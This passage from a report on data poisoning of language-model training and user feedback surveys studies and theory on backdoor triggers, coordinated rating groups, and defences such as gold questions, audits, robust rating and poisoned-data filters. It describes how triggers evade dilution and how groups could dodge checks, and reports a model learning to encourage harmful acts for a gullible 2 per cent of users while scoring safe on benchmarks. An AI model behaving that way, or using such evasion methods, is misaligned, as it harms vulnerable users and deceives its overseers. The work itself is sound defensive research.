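| 5,000 number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 outdated bird names for "Michael" | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | 10% | 61% |

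In the last row's experiment, the image classifier almost always read a patched 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7 even without clean data, as the poisoned images had taught it to do. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of those five digits, without the patch, made the behaviour spread to digits that nobody had poisoned.

#### Why this can happen

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the data can't show which of them is linked to German. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the name, because the task takes up most of the prompt and the name is a single word. The link to the task has no effect on ordinary questions, which don't involve continuing numbers. The clean lists contain the same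 task without any tendency towards German, so the model learns from them that the task is not responsible, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the habit that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration, which gives these results:

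| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Fraction of the habit shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 similar | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 similar | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 similar | 6% |

The model reproduces the general pattern of the results, including the three conditions for the effect. First, a trigger must distinguish the poisoned examples from the clean ones. When the researchers removed the names from all the lists, the German answers disappeared in every setting they tried. Second, the clean data must be similar to the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. Third, there must be enough poisoned examples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B when it was also trained on 100,000 clean ones.

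The regression model does not cover two findings. Another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the habit without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. Also, models learn from data in small batches, and once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the habit again.

The experiments used two small language models and an even smaller image classifier, and the researchers built all the poisoned data themselves. It is also unclear how often a real attacker's data would work only when mixed with other data. Still, a developer who trained a test model on a suspicious batch and saw no change could not safely conclude that the batch was harmless.

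The same might happen with user feedback. Suppose a group gives a thumbs-up to boastful answers, but only in conversations that mention one brand of headphones, while honest users mark down boastful answers about other brands. The honest ratings could help the model learn that boasting is welcome only for this brand. This is an extrapolation, since Clarke and colleagues trained on example answers, not ratings.

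### When the aim is to make a model worse in general

Dilution should work best against a group that wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model became at predicting ordinary, clean text, and how this damage depended on the poisoned share of the data.

If every part of training responds smoothly to the poisoned data, the damage grows with the square of the poisoned share, so cutting that share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. A well-trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. Pushing it a short distance sideways raises it very little, and pushing it half as far raises it a quarter as much.

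In their own training runs, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Halder and colleagues found that the damage followed powers of the poisoned share other than the square, and that the power changed during training and with model size. To explain how this could happen, they solved a simplified model in which each example gives information about only one feature. In this model, some examples are far more extreme than others, and the learner caps each example's influence at the level that does the least harm. The result depends on the number of clean examples per feature. The last two rows of the table assume that examples twice as extreme are a quarter as common.

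| Situation | Damage grows with | Effect of cutting the poisoned share to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Training responds smoothly | the square of the share | Damage falls to 1% |
| Many clean examples per feature | the share itself | Damage falls to 10% |
| Few clean examples per feature | the square root of the share | Damage falls to 32% |

If 1 per cent of a million ratings are poisoned and scattered at random, the damage depends on how many subjects the ratings cover. Spread equally over 1,000 subjects, they give each subject about 990 honest ratings and 10 poisoned ones, so the honest ratings dominate. Over 500,000 subjects, there are only two ratings per subject on average. About 98 per cent of subjects then have no poisoned rating, but the rest typically have one poisoned rating and only about two honest ones. Reducing the number of poisoned ratings leaves fewer subjects affected, but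 does not make the damage to each much smaller.

That outcome assumes the poisoned ratings fall at random. A coordinated group could instead put all its ratings on the thinly covered subjects. The theory also depends on strong simplifications, and Halder and colleagues say that its link to the training of real language models rests on assumptions nobody has yet established. The theory is more useful for explaining why dilution may be weaker than expected than for predicting the damage to a particular system.

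### Learning to treat a few users differently

A group's feedback can also escape dilution if the model can distinguish the group's members from other users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this effect in an experiment with no attacker. Over several rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct held new conversations, simulated users rated them thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation.

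In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice. A minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the minority shrank.

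The model could earn high ratings from both the 98 per cent and the 2 per cent of users by treating them differently. The minority supplied only 2 per cent of all the feedback but practically all of the feedback from users with that description. If training had produced one policy for everybody, the majority would probably have outweighed the minority.

Williams and colleagues also tried a form of dilution, mixing in examples from two public safety datasets until they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. The harmful behaviour declined very little. Suppose 200 of 10,000 rated conversations come from the vulnerable minority. Adding 30,000 safety examples cuts their share from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but if none of the new examples involves such a user, the training data still contain no direct evidence that these users should get different answers. The added examples did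 improve the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the models looked safer even though most of the harmful behaviour remained.

The researchers note that users could deliberately produce the same kind of behaviour by rewarding harmful answers to people with a particular profile. A group that did this would mostly affect people who resembled its members. To reach first-time voters, for example, its accounts would have to look like first-time voters to the model, and their ratings would then compete with those of real first-time voters. The experiment included no coordinated group or real users, and its simulated minority may have been more consistent than real people would be.

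### How far this applies to user feedback

Whether dilution works depends mainly on how much honest data there is about what the group wants to change. The next table shows whether dilution is likely to work against each of five aims. Only the last row is based on experiments with thumbs ratings, and those ratings were simulated.

| Group's aim | Honest data that should weaken it | Closest evidence |
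|---|---|---|
| Make answers worse on every subject | Almost all honest data | Text training and theory (Halder and colleagues) |
| Make the model ignore a common pattern | All data that shows the pattern | Theory for classifiers (Hardt and colleagues; Battiloro and colleagues) |
| Plant a claim about a rare subject | Data about that subject | Theory for classifiers and résumé tests (Hardt and colleagues) |
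| Plant a behaviour behind a unique trigger | Data that contains the trigger, and perhaps later clean training | Text training and fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues; Clarke and colleagues) |
| Change answers to one kind of user | Feedback from similar users | Simulated thumbs ratings (Williams and colleagues) |

The minimum number of thumbs-up ratings needed to manipulate a model could be much higher than 250. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues put into the training data averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the model learned to predict their text directly. A rating acts less directly, and in tests by Hilel and colleagues, poisoned examples written straight into the data were far more effective than ratings.

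There is also evidence that honest data can sometimes dilute triggers in preference tuning. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier attack on RLHF that failed to create a single trigger that worked for every kind of harmful behaviour when less than about 5 per cent of the preference data was poisoned. The separate reward model may have made the attack harder, as it did in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. The attack may also have been harder because complying with any harmful request is a broader behaviour than writing gibberish or switching to German. But a test that varies only the percentage cannot show whether the attack needed a minimum share or a minimum number of poisoned examples.

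The closest test with ratings is the sweep in *LLM Hypnosis*, where a few hundred poisoned ratings still had measurable effects when mixed with far more ordinary feedback. That feedback would hardly ever have mentioned the invented animals, so it lowered the group's share of all ratings but added almost no competing ratings about those animals. A more informative experiment would hold the number of poisoned ratings fixed and separately test the effect of adding honest ratings on unrelated subjects, on similar subjects without the trigger, and on the target subject itself. The results above suggest that unrelated ratings would change little, similar ones could help the attack, and only ratings on the target subject would reliably weaken it.

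A developer can act on this without waiting for the experiment, at least when it can guess the target. In the small-town election example, the group supplied 500 ratings and honest users supplied 100. Another 100,000 ratings from across the service might include only ten about the election, which would lower the group's share of election ratings from 83 to 82 per cent. If the developer instead asked people for 1,000 ratings about the election, the share would fall to 31 per cent. This targeted approach needs a hundredth as many ratings, but it can't help against a trigger that the developer doesn't know about.

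## Checking contributions against the developer's own judgments

Honest data weakens a group only where it relates to the group's target, which the developer may not know. The developer can also use *verification*, which means comparing contributions with judgments it trusts, usually from its staff or hired experts. These judgments cost far more than a user's click, so the developer needs to know how much protection a small number of them can give.

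### Gold questions

A developer can mix gold questions, whose answers it already knows, into a contributor's work and drop people who get too many wrong. This is the most common quality check in paid crowdsourcing, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020). Good gold questions have clear answers, look like ordinary tasks and rarely reach the same person twice. The set has to be fairly small, because experts usually write the answers and the developer pays contributors to answer questions that add nothing to the dataset.

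Clear answers are harder to find when contributors compare two chatbot replies. To find pairs with clear answers, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, used a trained reward model to predict people's choices and selected the pairs with the most certain predictions. On most of the six public datasets, when they took the most certain tenth of pairs, more than 90 per cent of the predictions matched the human label.

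They then tried such questions on 90 annotators. Those who answered all the gold questions correctly were more accurate on the other items than those who missed at least one. This difference was larger than the one found with questions that told annotators which option to select. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

When a bonus depends on the answers to gold questions, adding more of them helps only slowly, because annotators can cut their effort to the least they expect will pass. In the researchers' model, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts that loss by a little over half.

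A coordinated group can pass without knowing which questions are gold. If its members lie only about one brand of headphones and judge everything else honestly, they will fail only gold questions about that brand. They also gain most from lying on close comparisons, where a few votes can change the result, and close comparisons make poor gold questions. Gold questions are therefore much better at catching careless workers than at catching a group that lies selectively.

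### How workers can recognise gold questions

Because the gold set is small, more workers see each gold question than each ordinary one. In the larger of two real labelling jobs whose records Checco and colleagues studied, five workers judged each ordinary question and about 21 judged each gold question, a figure inferred from the job's totals.

They designed a browser plug-in that workers could use to exploit this difference. It turns each question into a short fingerprint and sends that to a shared server, which groups similar fingerprints, counts them and warns workers about questions that come up unusually often. Slightly altered versions of a question have similar fingerprints, so automatically generated variants give little protection.

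The researchers replayed the larger job as if every worker had used the plug-in and worked only on the flagged questions. Workers would have saved about half their time and stayed above the 70 per cent accuracy they needed to keep working. If only a tenth of the workers had shared fingerprints, they would have saved almost no time, because between them they would have seen a typical gold question only about twice, too rarely for it to stand out.

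In a separate experiment with 244 workers, people whose plug-in marked every gold question spent longer on those questions but did no worse on the others. These workers were trying to get paid, though, and a group that wanted to corrupt the data could use the same marks to lie only on the other questions.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions the alternative of having experts validate selected answers after contributors submit them. Contributors can't recognise a test item that the developer hasn't chosen yet.

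### Asking an expert to repeat the work

In expert re-labelling, an expert judges some of the same items as a contributor, and the developer measures how often they agree. The difficulty is that careful people often disagree about close comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a fraction $\eta$ of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree on an item is

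$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first answer and $p_e$ is the same probability for the expert. The table compares an annotator who is always careful with one who is careful 80 per cent of the time. The last column gives the number of checks that would tell them apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction.

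| Kind of comparison | $p$ and $p_e$ | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 96% | 87% | about 90 |
| Less clear | 0.8 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated that, on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test that knew how the whole population would choose would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and the company assesses them weekly, an expert has to repeat a large part of the work. They point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then have to assess the experts.

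One proposal is to show annotators some items twice and measure how often they repeat their answer. This needs no expert and works even when annotators have different tastes. However, it is designed to detect careless annotators. Members of a coordinated group who follow the same instruction each time will look perfectly consistent.

### Random audits

An audit examines a random sample of everything the developer has collected. If a fraction $q$ of the contributions is bad, $n$ checks find at least one bad contribution with probability

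$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the developer needs about $3/q$ checks.

| Bad examples | Total examples | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 3,000 |
| 250 | 1 million | about 12,000 |
| 250 | 10 million | about 120,000 |

The last two rows use the number of poisoned documents that was enough for an attack to succeed in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Unrelated clean data does not dilute such an attack, and the rows show that it also makes the poisoned examples harder to find.

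Finding one bad example does not remove the others. On average, 12,000 checks would turn up three of the 250 bad examples. If all 250 came from one account, the developer could trace the three and delete everything that account had submitted. But if each came from a different account, tracing the three would leave the other 247 in place. A developer that has cut the link between ratings and accounts cannot trace any of them.

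The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad example. If they recognise only half, the developer needs twice as many checks. Some attacks would pass almost any review. For example, Duan and colleagues altered images so that honest annotators would prefer them.

Innocent disagreements make the group's labels even harder to recognise. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite several studies that found noise in more than 20 per cent of labels in preference datasets. At that rate, a reviewer who checked 12,000 labels would find about 2,400 questionable ones, of which three would come from the group.

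A developer can check fewer ratings if it can guess which subject a group will target. Suppose a million ratings cover 10,000 subjects, with about 100 honest ratings on each, and the group has added its 250 to one of them. Checking three ratings on that subject would find a bad one with 98 per cent probability. Checking three on every subject would take 30,000 checks, more than a plain random audit. If the developer can narrow the likely targets to 100 sensitive subjects, it needs only 300 checks, but a group that knows the list will choose a subject that isn't on it.

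### What companies are known to check

People already check contributions at several points. Google's trained reviewers look at some feedback along with the conversation it came from, and reviewers examine the work of contractors who rate outputs for OpenAI. Platforms that collect preferences for image generators use gold questions and keep trust scores.

Two academic papers from 2025, each with a co-author at Meta, suggest that checks on preference data are fairly basic. Liu, Wang and colleagues call expert checking the usual method in industry. Liu, Cai and colleagues write that the current system relies on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks, and that the engineers who train models usually treat the resulting labels as the gold standard. Neither paper gives the fraction of labels that companies check, which an outsider would need to apply the audit formula.

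### A theorem for a dishonest majority

The checks so far test one contributor or one example at a time, but a developer can also use its own judgments to choose between whole groups of raters, even if most raters are dishonest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves how much rating this requires.

In the simplest version, $n$ raters evaluate $n$ items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning their judgments match the developer's on average and their errors are independent. The other raters can do anything, including collude, and they may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

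The developer assigns each rater up to $k$ randomly selected items. After the ratings are in, it rates $k_0$ items itself. It wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the items. With probability at least 99 per cent, it can find a set of that size whose average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the true best set, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{C_1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k_0 \ge \frac{C_2\,\log\!\big(1/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

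where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that the theorem does not specify. Neither requirement grows with $n$, so a developer with a million items needs to rate no more of them than one with 100,000. If there are more items than raters, each rater's load grows in proportion to the number of items per rater.

The theorem works because reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a cluster containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ of all raters. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can be that large, so if a fifth of the raters are reliable, there are at most five. The developer can rate a few random items and keep the cluster that agrees best with those ratings.

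#### Why the developer must rate something

If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, no method can succeed using the raters' judgments alone. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are reliable. Another 40 copy the reliable raters' behaviour but shuffle the items, treating item 1 as the reliable raters treat item 7, and so on. The two groups are equally large and equally consistent, and they make the same kinds of mistakes. The developer can't tell from the ratings which group is reliable, but can find out by rating a few items on which the groups differ.

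Methods that use only the raters' judgments can fail even when fewer than half the raters are dishonest. For example, if honest experts are right 80 per cent of the time, the truncated mean that Guo and Kong studied can be no better than a coin toss once adversaries make up 37.5 per cent of the panel. Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem still applies when 90 per cent of raters are dishonest, because the developer uses its own ratings to decide which cluster of raters to trust.

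#### How the proof works

The method looks for the clusters in the whole table of ratings at once, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Comparing raters in pairs isn't enough, because if each rater judges 10 of 10,000 items, two raters share only 0.01 items on average.

Let $\tilde A_{ij}$ be rater $i$'s rating of item $j$, or zero if there is none. The method looks for a second table, $M$, that marks each rater's favourite items with numbers between 0 and 1. With $m$ as the number of items, it maximises

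$$\sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}M_{ij}$$

under two limits. The marks in a row can add up to at most $\beta m$. The *nuclear norm* of $M$, which is roughly a measure of how many different patterns its rows contain, can be at most $\frac{2}{\alpha\varepsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}$.

The limit on each row stops spammers from gaining influence by giving top marks to half of all items when honest raters give them to only a tenth. The limit on patterns makes similar rows share information, so a rater's few ratings can help fill in the rest of the row.

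The proof then has three parts:

1. Honest errors are independent, so they don't form simple patterns across the table. Since $M$ can contain only a limited number of patterns, these errors have little effect on it.
2. Dishonest raters can affect the reliable raters' rows only through the shared limit on patterns, because the other limits apply to each row separately. Steinhardt and colleagues use Lagrangian duality, a technique that replaces a limit with a price, to prove that this influence is small.
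3. The developer scores each row using its own ratings, averages the best-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of the rows and turns the average into a definite set of items. A dishonest row can score well only by marking items that the developer also tends to rate highly.

The third part depends on the developer rating its items after everyone else has finished. The group therefore cannot prepare for them as it could for gold questions it had recognised.

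#### What the theorem requires in numbers

The table leaves out the unknown constants, and its fourth and fifth columns also leave out logarithms. The last column uses a lower requirement for each rater, $\log(1/\alpha)/(\min(\alpha,\beta)\,\varepsilon^2)$, which Steinhardt and colleagues hoped might be possible but did not prove.

| Reliable raters ($\alpha$) | Items wanted ($\beta$) | Permitted loss ($\varepsilon$) | Items the developer rates | Items each rater rates | Items each rater rates, if the hope is right |
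|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 50 | 10,000 | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 200 | 160,000 | 140 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 690 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1 | 200 | 20 million | 2,300 |

The developer's work is modest, and Steinhardt and colleagues show that it is close to the minimum possible when $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$. The raters have much more to do. At ten seconds a rating, 160,000 ratings would take one person about 11 forty-hour weeks. The researchers say that the number of ratings required is probably not optimal.

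The work required rises further when reliable raters only loosely agree with the developer. The general version of the theorem covers raters who are harsher or more lenient than the developer, as long as they tend to rank items in the same order. Suppose the developer's ratings are yes or no and each reliable rater matches them 60 per cent of the time. Each rater then has to do 81 times as much work, and the developer about nine times as much, to get the same accuracy as with raters who match the developer's ratings on average.

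Several of the conference's reviewers raised practical objections to *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* in their published reviews. One called the load on raters impractical, another pointed out that the developer must know $\alpha$ in advance, and two asked for a test in a real application. A reviewer also doubted that peer grading, one of the suggested uses, needs such a strong defence, since a strict penalty for cheating may deter most students if the teacher grades some of the papers. That argument is weaker for anonymous accounts, whose owners lose little if the developer closes them.

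The theorem's share is of raters, or of accounts if the developer can't tell when one person has several. Random assignment and a cap on the number of ratings from each rater stop a few very active members from supplying most of the ratings. Thumbs ratings have neither protection, because users choose what to rate.

The guarantee also covers only average quality, which is a serious weakness against a group with one target. Suppose a developer selects the best 500,000 of a million items with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The guarantee would still hold if 50,000 of the selected items were worthless replacements for perfect ones. To limit the number to 250, the developer would need $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ and, according to the formula, would have to provide about eight million ratings, more than the number of items. Even when the theorem protects a dataset's overall quality, it does not guarantee that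 a particular false claim about a rare drug has been kept out.

### Learning from a small verified sample

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the idea to other kinds of learning and defined the *semi-verified* model. In this model, the learner has a large dataset in which only a fraction $\alpha$ is honest, and a small set of verified examples from the honest source. It first uses the large dataset to produce a list of possible answers, at least one of which is nearly right, and then uses the verified examples to choose among them.

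Choosing from a list of $m$ answers takes about $\log m$ verified examples. If each example rules out half of the remaining answers, ten are enough for a list of 1,024. Choosing examples at random takes many more if the answers rarely differ. Telling apart two answers that differ on one item in a thousand takes about a thousand random checks, but a developer that can see where they differ needs to judge only one of those items.

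Researchers have since found better bounds for several versions of the problem, each with its own conditions.

#### Very few honest raters

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, studied items with yes-or-no answers. Each rater judges $r$ random items, and honest raters make independent errors with probability $p$. The developer can recover nearly all the answers from a fixed number of verified ones if the honest fraction of raters satisfies

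$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

With ten items per rater and no errors by honest raters, just over one rater in 1,024 has to be honest. The threshold rises to about one in 110 if honest raters are wrong 20 per cent of the time, and to about one in six if they are wrong 40 per cent of the time.

There are $2^r$ possible sets of answers to $r$ questions. Above the threshold, the fully correct set must appear more than $1/2^r$ of the time, so some other set must appear less often than that, and the method can rule it out. Doing this for every group of $r$ questions leaves only a few very different possibilities for the whole dataset, and the method uses the verified answers to choose between them. At the threshold, dishonest raters can make all $2^r$ sets equally common, so the ratings contain no information.

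The method needs more than about $n^r$ raters for $n$ items, so that enough people rate each group of $r$ items. With 1,000 items and ten ratings per rater, that is $10^{30}$ people. With two ratings per rater it is a million, but then more than a quarter of the raters must be honest, even if honest raters never make mistakes. The fixed number of verified answers can also be large. For the fast version of the method, it grows with $2^{2r}$, which is about a million when $r$ is ten.

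This method also allows a small fraction of final answers to be wrong. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the developer would have to verify a constant fraction of all the items to settle every answer. Verifying a small sample therefore can't generally rule out a few well-chosen lies.

#### Removing dishonest workers with each check

Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, train a classifier on labels from a crowd in which most workers may be dishonest. The number of verified labels their method needs does not grow with the dataset, and it needs only a constant multiple of the crowd labels that would be required if every label were correct.

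Suppose 20 per cent of workers are honest and each is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time on any item. At least 19.8 per cent of all workers will usually give the right label, so a wrong label can get at most 80.2 per cent of the votes. If a larger majority agrees on a label, that label must be right. If the majority is smaller, the developer verifies the item and removes everyone who got it wrong. Whichever side was wrong, this removes at least 19.8 per cent of the workers, and few of them will be honest. Dishonest workers can avoid removal only by helping to form large majorities for the right label.

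The proof requires honest workers to have an error rate below $\alpha/16$ on every item, which is 1.25 per cent in this example. Ordinary people can't meet that standard on some questions of fact. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60 per cent of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Such a low error rate is even less realistic for comparisons of chatbot answers.

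#### More accurate estimates

Charikar and colleagues' original method leaves an error that extra untrusted data does not remove. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list of candidates can reduce it. They studied the average of data that follows a bell curve in many dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the developer needs on the order of

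$$\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

verified points, however many dimensions the data has. If a quarter of the data is honest and the permitted error is 0.1, this is about 19,000 points, leaving out constants. With 10,000 dimensions, a developer that used only verified data would need about a million.

But the method would need an astronomically large untrusted dataset at this accuracy. Chen and colleagues call it efficient only when $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are fixed and the number of dimensions grows. They also cite earlier work that left open the best achievable accuracy for semi-verified learning. These results show that a small amount of trusted data can be surprisingly powerful in principle, but they do not provide a method for cleaning a chatbot's feedback.

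### When there is no correct answer

In Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem, a reliable rater is one who broadly agrees with the developer. That makes sense for judging whether a picture shows a cat, but on a matter of taste the method may just select the people who share the developer's taste. If 60 per cent of contributors honestly prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones, a developer whose staff prefer long answers will keep the second group. One conference reviewer asked what an expert's judgment would mean for the subjective ratings on Yelp and Amazon.

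Meister and Valiant suggest an answer, though mainly for market research. If a company wants to know what students like, it can hire some students to judge a few products and use their answers to find students' preferences in a much larger dataset. A chatbot developer could likewise have a random sample of its users, instead of its staff, do the checking. This would show whose preferences the developer was using as its standard, though it would not produce a correct answer to a question on which users differ.

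A random sample can also reveal that volunteered ratings are unrepresentative. Suppose 70 per cent of thumbs ratings favour a style, but only 55 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen users do. The sample's margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The developer still wouldn't know whether a group had manipulated the ratings or whether people who liked the style were keener to rate it.

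### When the checkers make mistakes

Liu, Wang and colleagues list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the reasons for poor annotations, and both can affect reviewers too. Suppose reviewers recognise 60 per cent of bad examples and wrongly flag 2 per cent of good ones. If they check 12,000 examples from the million that contain 250 bad ones, their chance of catching at least one is 83 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if they recognised every bad example. They will also raise about 240 false alarms, compared with an average of about two correct ones. A second reviewer could check only the flagged examples and dismiss most of the false alarms, as long as the two reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes.

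Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem allows for random errors in the developer's own ratings, which average out over enough items, but not for a bias that all the developer's reviewers share. If they all believe a false story about a drug, the method will favour the raters who believe it too, and having the same reviewers rate more items will not help.

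## Screening the data and testing the model before release

Reviewers can look at only a small fraction of a million ratings, but software can screen all of them. A developer can also use a training method that limits the harm from false labels, and test the finished model before releasing it.

### Finding poisoned examples from a few known ones

If an audit finds three of 250 poisoned examples, 247 remain in the data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, developed a filter that uses the few known poisoned examples to look for the rest. It needs a *verified set*, a small number of training examples that an expert has marked as clean or poisoned. In the main tests, this set contained only 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones.

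A neural network turns every picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same kind of thing get similar lists. The researchers trained it on a separate collection, out of the attacker's reach. The filter then gives each training picture $i$ a suspicion score:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and verified picture $j$, and is at most 1. The label $g_j$ is 1 if picture $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant $\tau$ sets how much more the closest matches count than the others. The filter removes pictures that score 0.5 or more.

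If $\tau = 13$ and a picture has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean examples and 0.9 to both poisoned ones, each poisoned example gets about 49 times the weight of a clean one. The score is 0.83, so the filter removes the picture. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the score would be 0.27 and the filter would keep the picture.

Han and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures, after poisoning 500 of them. They changed the poisoned pictures slightly but left the labels correct. Some attacks were designed to make a classifier misclassify one particular picture, and others to make it misclassify any picture containing a trigger.

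| Attack | What the attacker knows | Success without a filter | Success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target picture, two methods | The pretrained network that the developer will build on | 15–100% | 0% |
| One target picture, a third method | The classifier's design and training procedure | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Trigger, four versions | Pictures of the class to poison | 90–94% | 13–46% |

SAGE found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned examples in the attacks on one picture. It removed no more than 2 per cent of the dataset, although between 35 and 51 per cent of the removed pictures were clean. In one test, SAGE and a rival filter both held the attack to a 5 per cent success rate, but the rival discarded 40 per cent of the data. The attacks with a trigger remained fairly successful after filtering.

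Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hard part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86 per cent of poisoned examples of this kind. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14 per cent of the poisoned examples they check, they need about 1,400 checks on average to find two. If 250 examples in a million are poisoned, finding two takes about 8,000 checks on average, even if inspectors recognise every poisoned example they check.

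None of the attackers in these tests tried to evade SAGE. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do so by varying the poisoned examples more, so that the known ones no longer resemble the rest.

SAGE was tested only on pictures, and it would need changes before it could screen ratings. It compares what the examples contain and ignores their labels. It therefore could not distinguish a dishonest thumbs-up on an ordinary answer from an honest one, because the text is the same.

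### Accounts that act alike

A group's accounts may look ordinary one at a time but suspicious when the developer compares their records, as X does for Community Notes.

Comparing pairs of accounts to detect coordination requires long rating records. Suppose two unconnected people agree on 70 per cent of the items they both rate, independently from one item to the next. The chance that they agree on all of 20 shared items is $0.7^{20}$, or about 1 in 1,250. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 40,000 honest pairs would match by chance. With 50 shared items, only about one honest pair would.

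Two chatbot users hardly ever rate the same answer, so the developer would have to compare accounts more coarsely, such as by the subjects, timing and direction of their ratings. A group that expects this can give each account a different history. If 500 accounts each rate one answer about a town's election and otherwise ask about unrelated things, all they have in common is an interest in the election, which honest residents of the town also have.

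### Looking inside a reward model

A reward model bases its score on many internal numbers that people can't easily interpret. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed these numbers with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites them as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a refusal to help with a crime.

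The researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets. From 16,384 features, they picked out those whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o judged which of these were about safety, and the researchers kept 32. They treated a feature as safe if it was more active in the preferred answers and unsafe if it was more active in the rejected ones. Each comparison then got the score

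$$\frac{\Phi(\text{preferred})}{\text{length}} - \frac{\Phi(\text{rejected})}{\text{length}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the total activity of the safe features in an answer minus that of the unsafe ones, and length is the number of tokens. If the preferred answer has 2 units per token and the rejected one has −1, the score is 3. Flipping the label would make it −3, so a very low score may point to a wrong label.

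Shi and colleagues removed or flipped some of the labels, trained new reward models and measured how well the models distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones.

| Change to the data | Safety score, smaller model | Safety score, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Remove the 4% with the lowest scores | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Flip 0.5% at random | 93.2 | 94.7 |
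| Flip the 0.5% with the highest scores | 83.1 | 86.9 |
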